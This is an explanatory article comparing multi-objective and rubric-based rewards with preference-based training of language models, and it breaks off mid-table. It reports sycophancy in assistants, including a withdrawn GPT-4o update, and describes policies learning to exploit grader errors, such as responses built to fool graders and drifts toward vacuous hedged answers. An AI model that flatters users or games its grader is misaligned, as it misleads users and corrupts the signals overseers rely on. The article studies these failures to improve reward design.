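# Multi-objective reward functions as an alternative to preference-based training of AI systems

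## What a multi-objective reward is and how it differs from training on preferences

A multi-objective reward is a training signal for an AI system that combines separate scores on several stated objectives. For a language model, the objectives might be that an answer is correct, covers what the user asked about, breaks no safety rule, follows a required format and stays under a length limit. This approach is usually compared with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people, or models standing in for them, judge which of several answers is better, and the model is trained to produce answers like the preferred ones. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe RLHF as the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences. The two approaches train the model in nearly the same way but get the reward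 from different sources.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that developers have already trained to predict text and, usually, fine-tuned on examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. Developers give the model a prompt, and it writes several responses. One or more reward signals rate each response, and developers update the model's parameters to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. They then repeat the process with the next batch of prompts. The model in training is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

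Nobody has to show the policy a correct answer during this stage, so the reward carries almost all the information about what a good response is. The remainder comes from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, without which a policy in pursuit of reward can lose the fluency and variety it began with. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the quantity to maximise as the average, over prompts x and sampled responses y, of

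r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

Here r is the reward, π is the probability that the policy gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by 0.23. Developers differ a good deal in how close they keep the policy to the starting model. For the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which allows the policy to move far from where it started.

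### Preferences and the single score

Preference-based training gets its reward from comparisons. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that is better overall. The labeller can also be a language model. For the helpfulness part of its recipe, DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Developers then adjust a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number per response, until its numbers predict the choices.

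The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that labellers will choose A about 73% of the time. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. The loss used in fitting is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. That loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

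The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. The scale therefore has no fixed zero or pass mark. If both responses to a maths question are wrong, the reward model will still rank one above the other, and its scores need not indicate that either is wrong.

The single number also combines every reason a labeller might have had. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things it compresses, along with the labeller's culture and the interface they used. A labeller who chose A for its accuracy and another who chose it for its friendliness leave the same record. *Preference-only training* is reinforcement learning in which a reward model of this kind is the only reward. It is best suited to questions without a right answer, such as which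 of two short poems about a goldfish is better (Lambert's example).

### From a reward to an update

The training algorithm has to compare a reward of 0.6 with something to determine whether to make a response more or less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that DeepSeek used for R1, compares it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The algorithm samples a group of responses (16 per question for R1) and computes each one's *group-relative advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

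Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and the reward for each is the fraction of ten tests that its code passes. The mean reward is 0.6, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.14. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), gives a standard deviation of 0.187.

| Response | Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
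| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

The update makes A more likely, makes C and D less likely, and doesn't push B either way. The algorithm limits how much credit it gives for shifting a token's probability, which keeps each step small. The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four would give A an advantage of 1.39. *OR Else* also adds a small constant to the denominator for groups whose rewards barely vary. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

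Response B fails four tests out of ten but is not penalised, and in a weaker group the same code would have earned a positive advantage. So even when the reward measures something absolute, such as passing tests, the update depends on how a response compares with the other responses in its group. With more than one reward, it also matters whether the designer adds the scores before or after this normalisation.

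### Several scores at once

The theory of decisions with several goals predates chat models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single reward with a *vector reward*, a list of two or more numbers, one per objective. One of its examples is a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, irrigation water and a low flood risk. For a coding assistant, the vector might contain the fraction of tests passed and a 1 or 0 for whether the output stays within a length limit.

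With a single score, any two policies can be ranked by their averages or are tied, but with a vector of scores, some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose that, averaged over a set of prompts, policy P scores 0.80 on tests and 0.60 on length, policy Q scores 0.70 and 0.90, and policy R scores 0.65 and 0.85. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Q dominates R because it is better on both objectives. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, since P writes better code and Q keeps to the length limit more often. The policies that no other policy dominates, here P and Q, make up the *Pareto front*. Switching from a policy on the front to any other available policy can improve one objective only by worsening another.

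Choosing between P and Q requires knowing how much each objective matters. Hayes and colleagues call the function that supplies this information a utility or scalarisation function. For language-model rewards, a plainer name is *aggregation rule*, meaning the formula that turns several scores into one training signal. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With equal weights, P scores 0.70 and Q scores 0.80. If tests carry 90% of the weight and length 10%, P scores 0.78 and Q scores 0.72, so P now ranks higher. R scores lower than Q under any positive weights.

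Hayes and colleagues would often keep the reward vector until late, training a set of policies and letting the people affected choose among them. Language-model developers usually reduce it to a single number early, because an ordinary GRPO update needs one advantage per response. In most current recipes, the vector therefore exists only between scoring a response and applying the aggregation rule.

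### Two meanings of "multi-objective"

The research literature uses the term "multi-objective reward" for two rather different things, one of which is the approach of Zhou and colleagues. They observe that people disagree about what they want from a model, and that a reward model fitted to average preferences hides the disagreement. They therefore propose asking for feedback on each dimension separately. One of their experiments used 10,000 examples from a dataset called BeaverTails, which records which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. They train a separate reward model on each set of judgements and combine the models using a weight vector. Training one policy for each of many weight vectors produces an approximate Pareto front, from which different groups of users could pick a policy. Every component of this reward is still a Bradley-Terry preference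 score, with no fixed zero point and no passing threshold.

In the other meaning, a *grader*, either a program or a language model, checks the response against a stated standard. This standard is a *non-preference objective*, such as passing a set of tests, obeying a rule or staying under a given length. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes two common families of such rewards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers mathematics and code, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Rubric-based rewards extend the idea to open-ended tasks, where a language model checks the response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that is usually weighted and often specific to one prompt. Even when an answer can be verified, the developer must still decide what else to reward, such as style or brevity, and by how much.

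Shan and Shao define the rubric reward as a weighted sum of scores on each criterion, and Zhou and colleagues' combined reward is also a weighted sum of scores. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether an objective measures preference or something else. A preference score is wrong if it fails to predict which response people would choose, while a score on a non-preference objective is wrong if it is high for a response that doesn't meet the standard. For example, code that crashes on an empty list fails the empty-list test even if every labeller liked it.

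The checked objectives still depend on human preference. Somebody decided that answers should stay under 200 words and how much to penalize breaking that limit. But they made that choice openly and before seeing the responses, and another person can read it and object. From here on, "multi-objective reward" means a reward built from checked objectives. The work on several preference dimensions remains useful mainly for its mathematics of weights and Pareto fronts, which applies regardless of where the scores come from.

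### Where common signals fall

Actual training recipes mix the two kinds. DeepSeek's R1 had an accuracy reward, based on comparing the final answer with the known one or running code against test cases, and an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. It also had a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, the helpfulness reward model described above, and a safety reward model. A reward that adds non-preference objectives to a preference reward model is a *hybrid reward*. The published formula sums all five scores, but no response received all five. Reasoning questions got the accuracy checks, while general questions went to either the helpfulness model or the safety model.

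| Signal | Where the score comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program runs the code | Non-preference |
| Format check | A program looks for required tags or layout | Non-preference |
| Rule check | A program or language model compares the response with a written rule | Non-preference |
| Rubric item | A grader, usually a language model, judges one criterion | Non-preference in form; depends on where the criterion came from |
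| Length | A count against a limit, or a reward model's learned leaning | Either |
| Helpfulness reward model | A fit to comparisons between responses | Preference-based |
| Thumbs-up data | A user's reaction to one response | Borderline, closer to preference |

Rubric items are the hardest to classify, because a grader can check each one against a single response, but the criteria themselves sometimes come from preferences. "Mentions that the drug interacts with alcohol", for example, can be checked without seeing any other response. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with multimodal models, starts with pairs that have a recorded preference, has a model write five candidate rubrics per pair explaining why the preferred response won, and checks whether each rubric supports the original choice. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable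 LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict which of two responses the labellers preferred. These rubrics are easier to read than a bare score, but they restate the labellers' preferences, so a developer who adopts them to avoid the labellers' biases should expect to keep many of those biases.

Conversely, what looks like preference training can rely on a checked standard, either in its labels or in how its judge was trained. Lambert describes preference pairs for prompts such as "respond in all lowercase", where a program checks which response obeyed and labels it as preferred. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's comparative judgements of several responses as the reward, after training that judge on problems with verifiable answers.

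A learned scorer can grade responses against a stated rule, though fallibly, instead of modelling preferences. DeepSeek trained its safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) notes that a developer can write an explicit rule against long responses, or a reward model can come to favour shorter ones. Only the explicit rule is a non-preference objective, because nobody stated a limit in the second case.

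Thumbs-up data is a form of preference data, even though users rate a single response instead of comparing several. It resembles a check because it gives each response a yes or no, but it records only that a user was pleased, for whatever reason, and not whether the response met a standard. OpenAI added such data as an extra reward signal in an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and within days began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The reward already had several components before the update, and adding another measure of what users liked did not make it any better at distinguishing good answers from agreeable ones.

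## Reasons to replace the preference signal, and reasons to keep it

A developer who already has a reward model fitted to preferences needs a reason to write out objectives and build graders for them. The best-measured reason is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants and found that preference data tends to favour responses that match users' views. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a well-known case, but an incident doesn't show how training produces the behaviour.

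### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mechanism. Take a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. The starting model will sometimes agree and sometimes correct the user. Training that maximises reward minus a penalty for drift has a known ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

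π₀(y given x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π₀ and β are the starting model and the penalty strength from the previous section, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1.0 and every correction 0.5. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by 7.4 and that of corrections by 2.7, so after rescaling the model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.25, it agrees 76% of the time.

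Real scores vary within each group, so agreement rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among corrections. The size of the increase depends on the starting model. If that model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards with β at 0.5 would bring it to 2.7%, so training hardly changes a model that already corrects the user almost every time.

Light optimisation favours the group of responses with the higher mean reward. Heavy optimisation can favour the other group, because exponential weighting gives rare, very high scores most of the influence. Shapira and colleagues construct an example where agreeing responses all score moderately, while most corrections score zero and a few score very highly. In this example, light training favours agreement, but heavy training favours correction. A developer who checks only mean rewards could therefore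 wrongly predict which behaviour training will favour.

The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting has to come from the labels, and only from pairs with one response of each kind. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response in those pairs. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower mean reward. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds is about −0.09, so correction gets the higher mean reward.

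To test how often reward models favour agreement over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a model told to support the user and 64 from one told to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. Agreement earned the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled N responses per prompt from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned more reward and fell on the others. A model trained by reinforcement learning on preferences was also more sycophantic than the checkpoint it started from.

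The 30–40% figure is less reliable than it looks. The reward models were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment, so the models may have been responding partly to the encouraging style of the agreeing answers. On most prompts, the correction still received the higher reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the reward model and subtracting a penalty λ whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest λ that keeps training from increasing this agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of exp(r/β), or zero if agreement wasn't going to rise. In the muscle example it is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to the original 30%, but no lower. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary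 preference-trained policy. They did not test the penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

This repair adds a non-preference objective, "does not endorse the user's false claim", to preference training, which makes the reward a hybrid. Somebody has to supply a detector for agreement and identify which prompts contain a false belief. The policy can also learn to exploit the detector's errors, a common weakness of graders.

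Other repairs target the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worst when people label responses to their own prompts, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts, and that having someone else label the responses would reduce it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a tool for finding such biases before training. It groups the preference data by topic, estimates how strongly the labels in each group favour or disfavour a given trait, and keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. A developer can then see whether labellers reward a trait on every topic or only where it makes sense.

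In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models against sycophancy without a preference reward model. They paired each question with two opposing passages of evidence and added claims of authority at three levels of pressure. Their reward has five terms: resisting pressure, following the evidence, taking the position the evidence supports, avoiding generic agreement and, in maths and physics, being correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models, by up to 17 points on a test with kinds of pressure absent from training. This shows that stated objectives can reduce sycophancy. But the main comparison is with the same models before this training, so it doesn't show that cleaner preference data would have done worse.

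### Preferences as evidence of a standard

When people prefer sycophantic answers, their preferences depart from the truth, a standard that nearly everyone accepts. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that even accurately measured preferences are the wrong target. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or health, so a system that learns only the ranking has little to guide it in a new case.

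Much of the reply to this objection comes from the same paper. Labellers in RLHF usually judge things like how well a response follows the instructions, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". They argue that many existing methods already fit models to standards of this sort, even though the result is described as matching preferences. If so, a developer can meet a good part of the objection by asking labellers a narrower question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preferences as proxies for values and reject them only as the target.

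Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may prefer neither, without regarding the two as equal. Neither a reward model nor a weighted sum of stated objectives can represent this, because both give each option a single number, and any two numbers are either ranked or tied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three steps, which are to evaluate the options by each value separately, make the values comparable where possible, and then decide. They mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as one way to implement this. However, the second step can leave options unranked, whereas a GRPO reward with fixed weights always ranks or ties them. Incompleteness is therefore a reason to keep scores separate for longer, as Hayes and colleagues recommend, but not a reason to prefer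 one single-number reward over another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single number for narrow tasks such as maths homework, where people readily trade correctness against verbosity.

Preferences can also rest on ignorance or bad circumstances. Aiming for what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer corrects for mistaken beliefs, but it gives no guidance when an addictive or oppressive environment has changed what someone wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this point to AI itself, arguing that interaction with a system helps form preferences, so a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped their wants. Better data wouldn't solve this problem, because it would come from people the system had already influenced. This part of the philosophical case most clearly shows the need for a standard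 from outside the interaction.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises preference training for optimising against a snapshot taken when the data was collected. A rubric of stated standards also becomes outdated, although rewriting one line of it takes less work than collecting new comparisons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards suited to its role instead of matching preferences. In their sketch, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, leaves room for the user's values to change, and may refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a negotiated standard could still give copyright holders a veto.

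Later papers differ on how far to take this. *Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that role-appropriate standards may override preferences in some circumstances, while *Position* (2026) opposes aligning AI with aggregated preferences at all and calls for systems that are "accurate rather than flattering". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is a research agenda without a training experiment, and some of its standards would be easier to grade than others. A grader could probably check whether an answer acknowledges that a choice is hard, but would have much more difficulty checking whether it respects someone's autonomy.

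### Whether prohibitions are easier to state

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes asking what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better, so that the standards can be checked. "Better" mixes accuracy, tone, detail and much else, and the right amount of each depends on the others. A labeller's single choice loses most of that information but still reflects agreement with the user, which is an easy correlate of quality to learn. Cheng argues that prohibitions are discrete, independent of each other, stable across contexts and checkable one at a time. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of allowed responses, and with enough of them, whatever a competent model can still write should be roughly acceptable.

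Prohibitions narrow the set of acceptable responses, but they don't guarantee that any of the remaining ones are good. A blank reply contains no malware, invents no citations and reveals no private data. Excluding it takes a rule such as "do not leave the question unanswered", which is a demand for helpfulness phrased as a prohibition. Most criteria can be rephrased this way. For example, "cover the side effects" and "do not omit the side effects" are the same test. A criterion is easy to use if a grader can settle it by reading the response, which has little to do with whether the criterion contains the word "not".

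Mohsin and colleagues found that their reward terms for resisting pressure and following evidence did not rule out vacuous answers, a practical version of the blank reply. They added a term that rewards taking a position, but hedged, agreeable answers could still score moderately, so they added a further penalty. Without a minimum length, the policy also drifted toward short, hedged responses, and its average response fell below 60 tokens by step 400.

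Prohibitions are also not always discrete and stable. Cheng's examples include the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, which anyone can mark wrong, but harm is harder to judge. *PluriHarms* (2026) models people's harmfulness ratings using 64 features of the prompt and 31 demographic and psychological measures of the rater to explain why raters disagree. A rule against harmful content needs a threshold on that scale, and people will disagree about where to set it.

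Cheng's position paper takes its evidence from other work. The most striking result is that Negative Sample Reinforcement, which penalises wrong reasoning and never rewards correct reasoning, matches standard reinforcement learning on maths benchmarks. But wrong reasoning is identified using problems with known answers, and the same check could have identified correct reasoning. The result is therefore good evidence that verifiable rewards work and that a pretrained model already gives correct answers some probability, but weak evidence that prohibitions have a special advantage. Two other methods on Cheng's list learn from responses that people disliked or marked undesirable, which is still preference data in the broad sense. Cheng also attributes the lower sycophancy of Anthropic's Claude to training on written principles, but companies' models differ in too many ways for that comparison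 to isolate the cause.

Cheng also claims that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in the structure of the signal. The findings of Shapira and colleagues don't support a claim that strong. In their analysis, the direction of drift depends on what labellers chose, and the reward models favoured the correction on most of their prompts.

Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify by listing what to avoid. The proposal is a sensible hybrid reward that uses constraints for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, and preference learning for the rest.

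### What comparisons capture that written criteria miss

People can often tell which of two pieces of work is better without being able to say why, and a list of criteria covers only what its author thought of. The clearest measurement comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied long research reports, a kind of work with no reference answer. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree made 5,651 comparisons between pairs of reports, with at least three experts on each pair. On held-out pairs, general rubrics written by people picked the experts' preferred report 48.78% of the time, about the same as chance.

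Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident errors and kept the best two for each query, so the general rubric was tested only on pairs that were close in quality. It might have separated good reports from bad ones well. But a policy that has stopped making obvious mistakes also produces reports that are close in quality, and for those the rubric gave no guidance about what the experts valued.

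They solved this by learning the rubrics from the comparisons. A language model writes a rubric for a query, and a judge model scores both reports on each criterion. The rubric gets +1 if the weighted average of its scores puts the experts' choice first and −1 otherwise. A judge's score for the rubric's quality also counts towards the reward, and a rubric in an invalid format loses a point. The table shows how often the resulting rubrics agreed with the experts when the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote them.

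| How the rubric writer was prepared | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 58.54% |
| Trained on a judge's opinion of the rubrics | 61.50% |
| Trained on the experts' preferences | 64.81% |
| Trained on all the signals together | 65.68% |

Two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons. Lv and colleagues treat this as a practical ceiling, although a model predicting the majority vote could in principle exceed it. Most of the improvement over prompting came with the preference data. The last step in the table is a difference of about five pairs in a test set of about 570.

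The learned rubrics also worked better as a training reward. On DeepResearch Bench, where language models judge the reports, one research agent scored 41.8 before this training, 42.9 after training with general rubrics, 43.4 with rubrics written by GPT-5, and 49.3 with the learned ones. This shows that learning from preferences improves rubrics. It doesn't show whether rubrics are a better reward than preferences, because Lv and colleagues did not train the agent directly on a preference reward model.

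Learned criteria can inherit labellers' biases. The risk was probably low here, because the queries were research questions generated from a knowledge graph and mostly contained no user opinion for the experts to side with. The same method applied to ordinary chat data could produce a criterion such as "validates the user's view". A reader could at least spot that criterion and delete it, which nobody can do with a parameter in a reward model.

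Another objection is that preferences cannot be replaced, because somebody's preferences still determine the objectives and weights. Developers tend to neglect this. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that work on alignment often leaves the target population underdefined and rarely grounds its design choices in theory. A few engineers writing a rubric may also represent fewer people than a large pool of labellers would.

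People's preferences still shape the choice of criteria, but this objection doesn't support using comparisons as the reward, because choosing a standard and choosing between two finished answers are open to different errors. A flattering answer can win a comparison, but it can't change a rule that somebody wrote before seeing it. The objection does raise the question of who should write the criteria and who can contest them.

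### Where replacement is justified

A useful test for whether to replace the preference signal is whether better labellers, answering a better question, would remove the fault. They might remove sycophancy about matters of opinion, so the measured evidence of it mostly supports cleaner labels or an added penalty. When the correct answer is known, or the requirement is a format or word limit, asking which response people like adds a source of error for no benefit, and a developer should check the response directly. If the system may be shaping what its users want, new labels from those users can't help, and the standard has to come from elsewhere.

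For the quality of an essay or a long report, the evidence favours keeping preference comparisons, either to train a reward model or to learn grading criteria. Without them, the reward would not penalise failures that the rubric's author forgot to list. It is therefore better to decide separately for each objective whether to replace the preference model, and each objective removed from it needs a reliable grader.

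## Turning each objective into a score

A grader can't directly check whether a medical answer is "good", so a developer has to list the ways an answer could fail, reduce the list to criteria that measure different things, and choose a grader for each. For example, a user with a headache who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether ibuprofen is safe and want the answer in at most 100 words.

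### From possible failures to criteria

The developer can write a criterion for each way an answer to this question could fail. The answer could approve ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. It could rule out ibuprofen without giving a reason, suggest no other painkiller, or run past 100 words. Less obviously, it could treat the headache as routine, when a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin can be a sign of bleeding in the brain.

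Criteria that follow the prompt too literally can miss what the user wants. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the words of the request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. The paper's experts therefore read several model responses first, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and write the criteria from that restatement.

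In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) have a language model write the criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing any responses, because comparing responses reveals only their differences and misses requirements that all of them meet or all of them fail. If every response now warns about bleeding but the reward doesn't score the warning, the policy can later drop it without losing reward. The model keeps a criterion only if it follows from the task, can be met by very different good answers, would apply to new responses, affects whether a response succeeds or fails, and doesn't repeat another criterion.

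Repetition among rubric items is easy to miss, and it gives the repeated subject extra weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a seven-item rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The full calculated dose is 780 milliequivalents, but the safe answer is to give about 150 over the first four hours. One item requires the formula and another requires the steps of the same calculation. Under the paper's averaging weights, those two items make up 32% of the reward. Two more items, on the danger of correcting the acidity too fast, make up 30%. The safe dose, which is what the patient would receive, makes up 19%. Nobody chose these proportions, which result from writing two items each for the calculation and the danger but only one for the dose.

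Criteria can also depend on each other. An explanation of why the first dose should be partial is worth little in an answer that recommends the full dose. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, warn that a plain weighted sum ignores such dependencies and gives credit for a criterion even when the answer fails the one it depends on.

The usual advice is to make each criterion test one thing, but criteria can be split too finely. If a developer divided "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" into one criterion for the amount and one for the period, an answer recommending all 780 mEq over four hours would earn half the credit despite recommending a dangerous dose. Mehta and colleagues recommend stopping at the smallest unit that is still meaningful, because smaller pieces give partial credit to confidently wrong answers.

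### Choosing a grader for each criterion

Four kinds of grader cover most criteria.

| Grader | Suitable for | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A known answer, a required tag, a forbidden word | The final answer equals 780 | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Test suite | Code | The function passes ten tests | Covers only the cases somebody wrote |
| Measured quantity | Length, running time, share of words in one language | At most 100 words | Needs a limit or a scale |
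| Language model answering yes or no | Meaning | The answer advises against ibuprofen | Can misread the response or credit confident wording |

A program is the better choice for any criterion it can check, but the value to check is often embedded in free text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle this in two stages for questions about images. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compares it with the target. Criteria that don't reduce to a value go to a language-model judge, which gives no credit, half credit or full credit. Yu and colleagues forbid having the extractor output "true" for a complex claim and the program then confirm that the value is "true", because the language model would already have made the judgement and the program would add nothing.

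They also hide the target from the extractor, which might otherwise copy the right answer from its instructions instead of finding it in the response. To test this, they wrote 1,000 abnormal responses. A quarter contained reasoning but no final answer, and another quarter were designed to fool the grader. The table shows how often each version of the grader gave undeserved credit.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False credit, no final answer | False credit, designed to fool |
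|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden, program checks the value | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Target and image visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three versions are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who measured only that would have no reason to prefer the safest one. Even the safest version gave false credit to almost a fifth of the responses designed to fool it, and training will push a policy toward such responses. The 95% figure measures agreement with labels chosen by a vote among several language models, not by experts.

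Liu and Wang's grader is a small language model that can choose when to run Python, and it grades each response separately. For criteria that code can check, such as word counts, forbidden terms or arithmetic, it writes a short program and bases its verdict on the output. It judges relevance or reasoning by reading the response. If a program fails, the grader can repair it, up to a limit of three runs. A required property scores zero if there isn't enough evidence for it.

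One test prompt required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. The tool-using grader counted the letters and preferred the correct response in all six runs. A grader that only read the responses applied the same rule and chose the wrong one every time.

The tool-using grader also produced better policies. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against it with GRPO raised the model's average score on tests of instruction following and chat from 53.9 to 56.6 or 57.4, depending on which version of the rubric writer supplied the criteria. Training with two graders that compare responses in pairs without tools gave averages of 55.1 and 51.8. Those graders used differently written rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of running code.

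Python can count the words in the warfarin answer but can't determine whether ibuprofen is dangerous, and this grader has no search tool. Mehta and colleagues suggest putting the correct fact into the criterion, so the grader can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. For example, "Gives correct advice about ibuprofen" becomes "advises against ibuprofen unless the user's doctor has approved it". Whoever writes the criterion then makes the medical judgement, and should be able to do so.

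### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, ran one of the clearest tests of this approach on questions without a single checkable answer. They set four requirements for a rubric:

- It should rest on expert knowledge of the facts and reasoning that a correct answer needs, ideally from human experts or a good substitute for them.
- It should cover several sides of quality, including accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and should name common mistakes, which they call pitfalls.
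- It should show which criteria matter more, so that a factual error costs more than clumsy wording.
- Each item should be gradable by itself, without outside information or specialist knowledge.

Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. They were asked for 7 to 20 items per prompt and labeled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The resulting medicine and science datasets have about 20,000 prompts each and average 7.5 items per prompt.

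They tried two ways of producing the reward. In the explicit version, a language model answers yes or no for each item, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response one grade from 1 to 10, which the developers rescale to between 0 and 1. The implicit version did better overall, and it needs no hand-set weights. But it never produces separate scores, so a developer can't find out which objective a response failed or change how much one objective counts.

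The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It was trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 responses per prompt graded by GPT-4o-mini. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on direct ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so the policy may partly have learned to fit that grader's biases. That can't explain the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

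In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics by training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. They used the implicit version for every rubric.

| Training signal | Score on the held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
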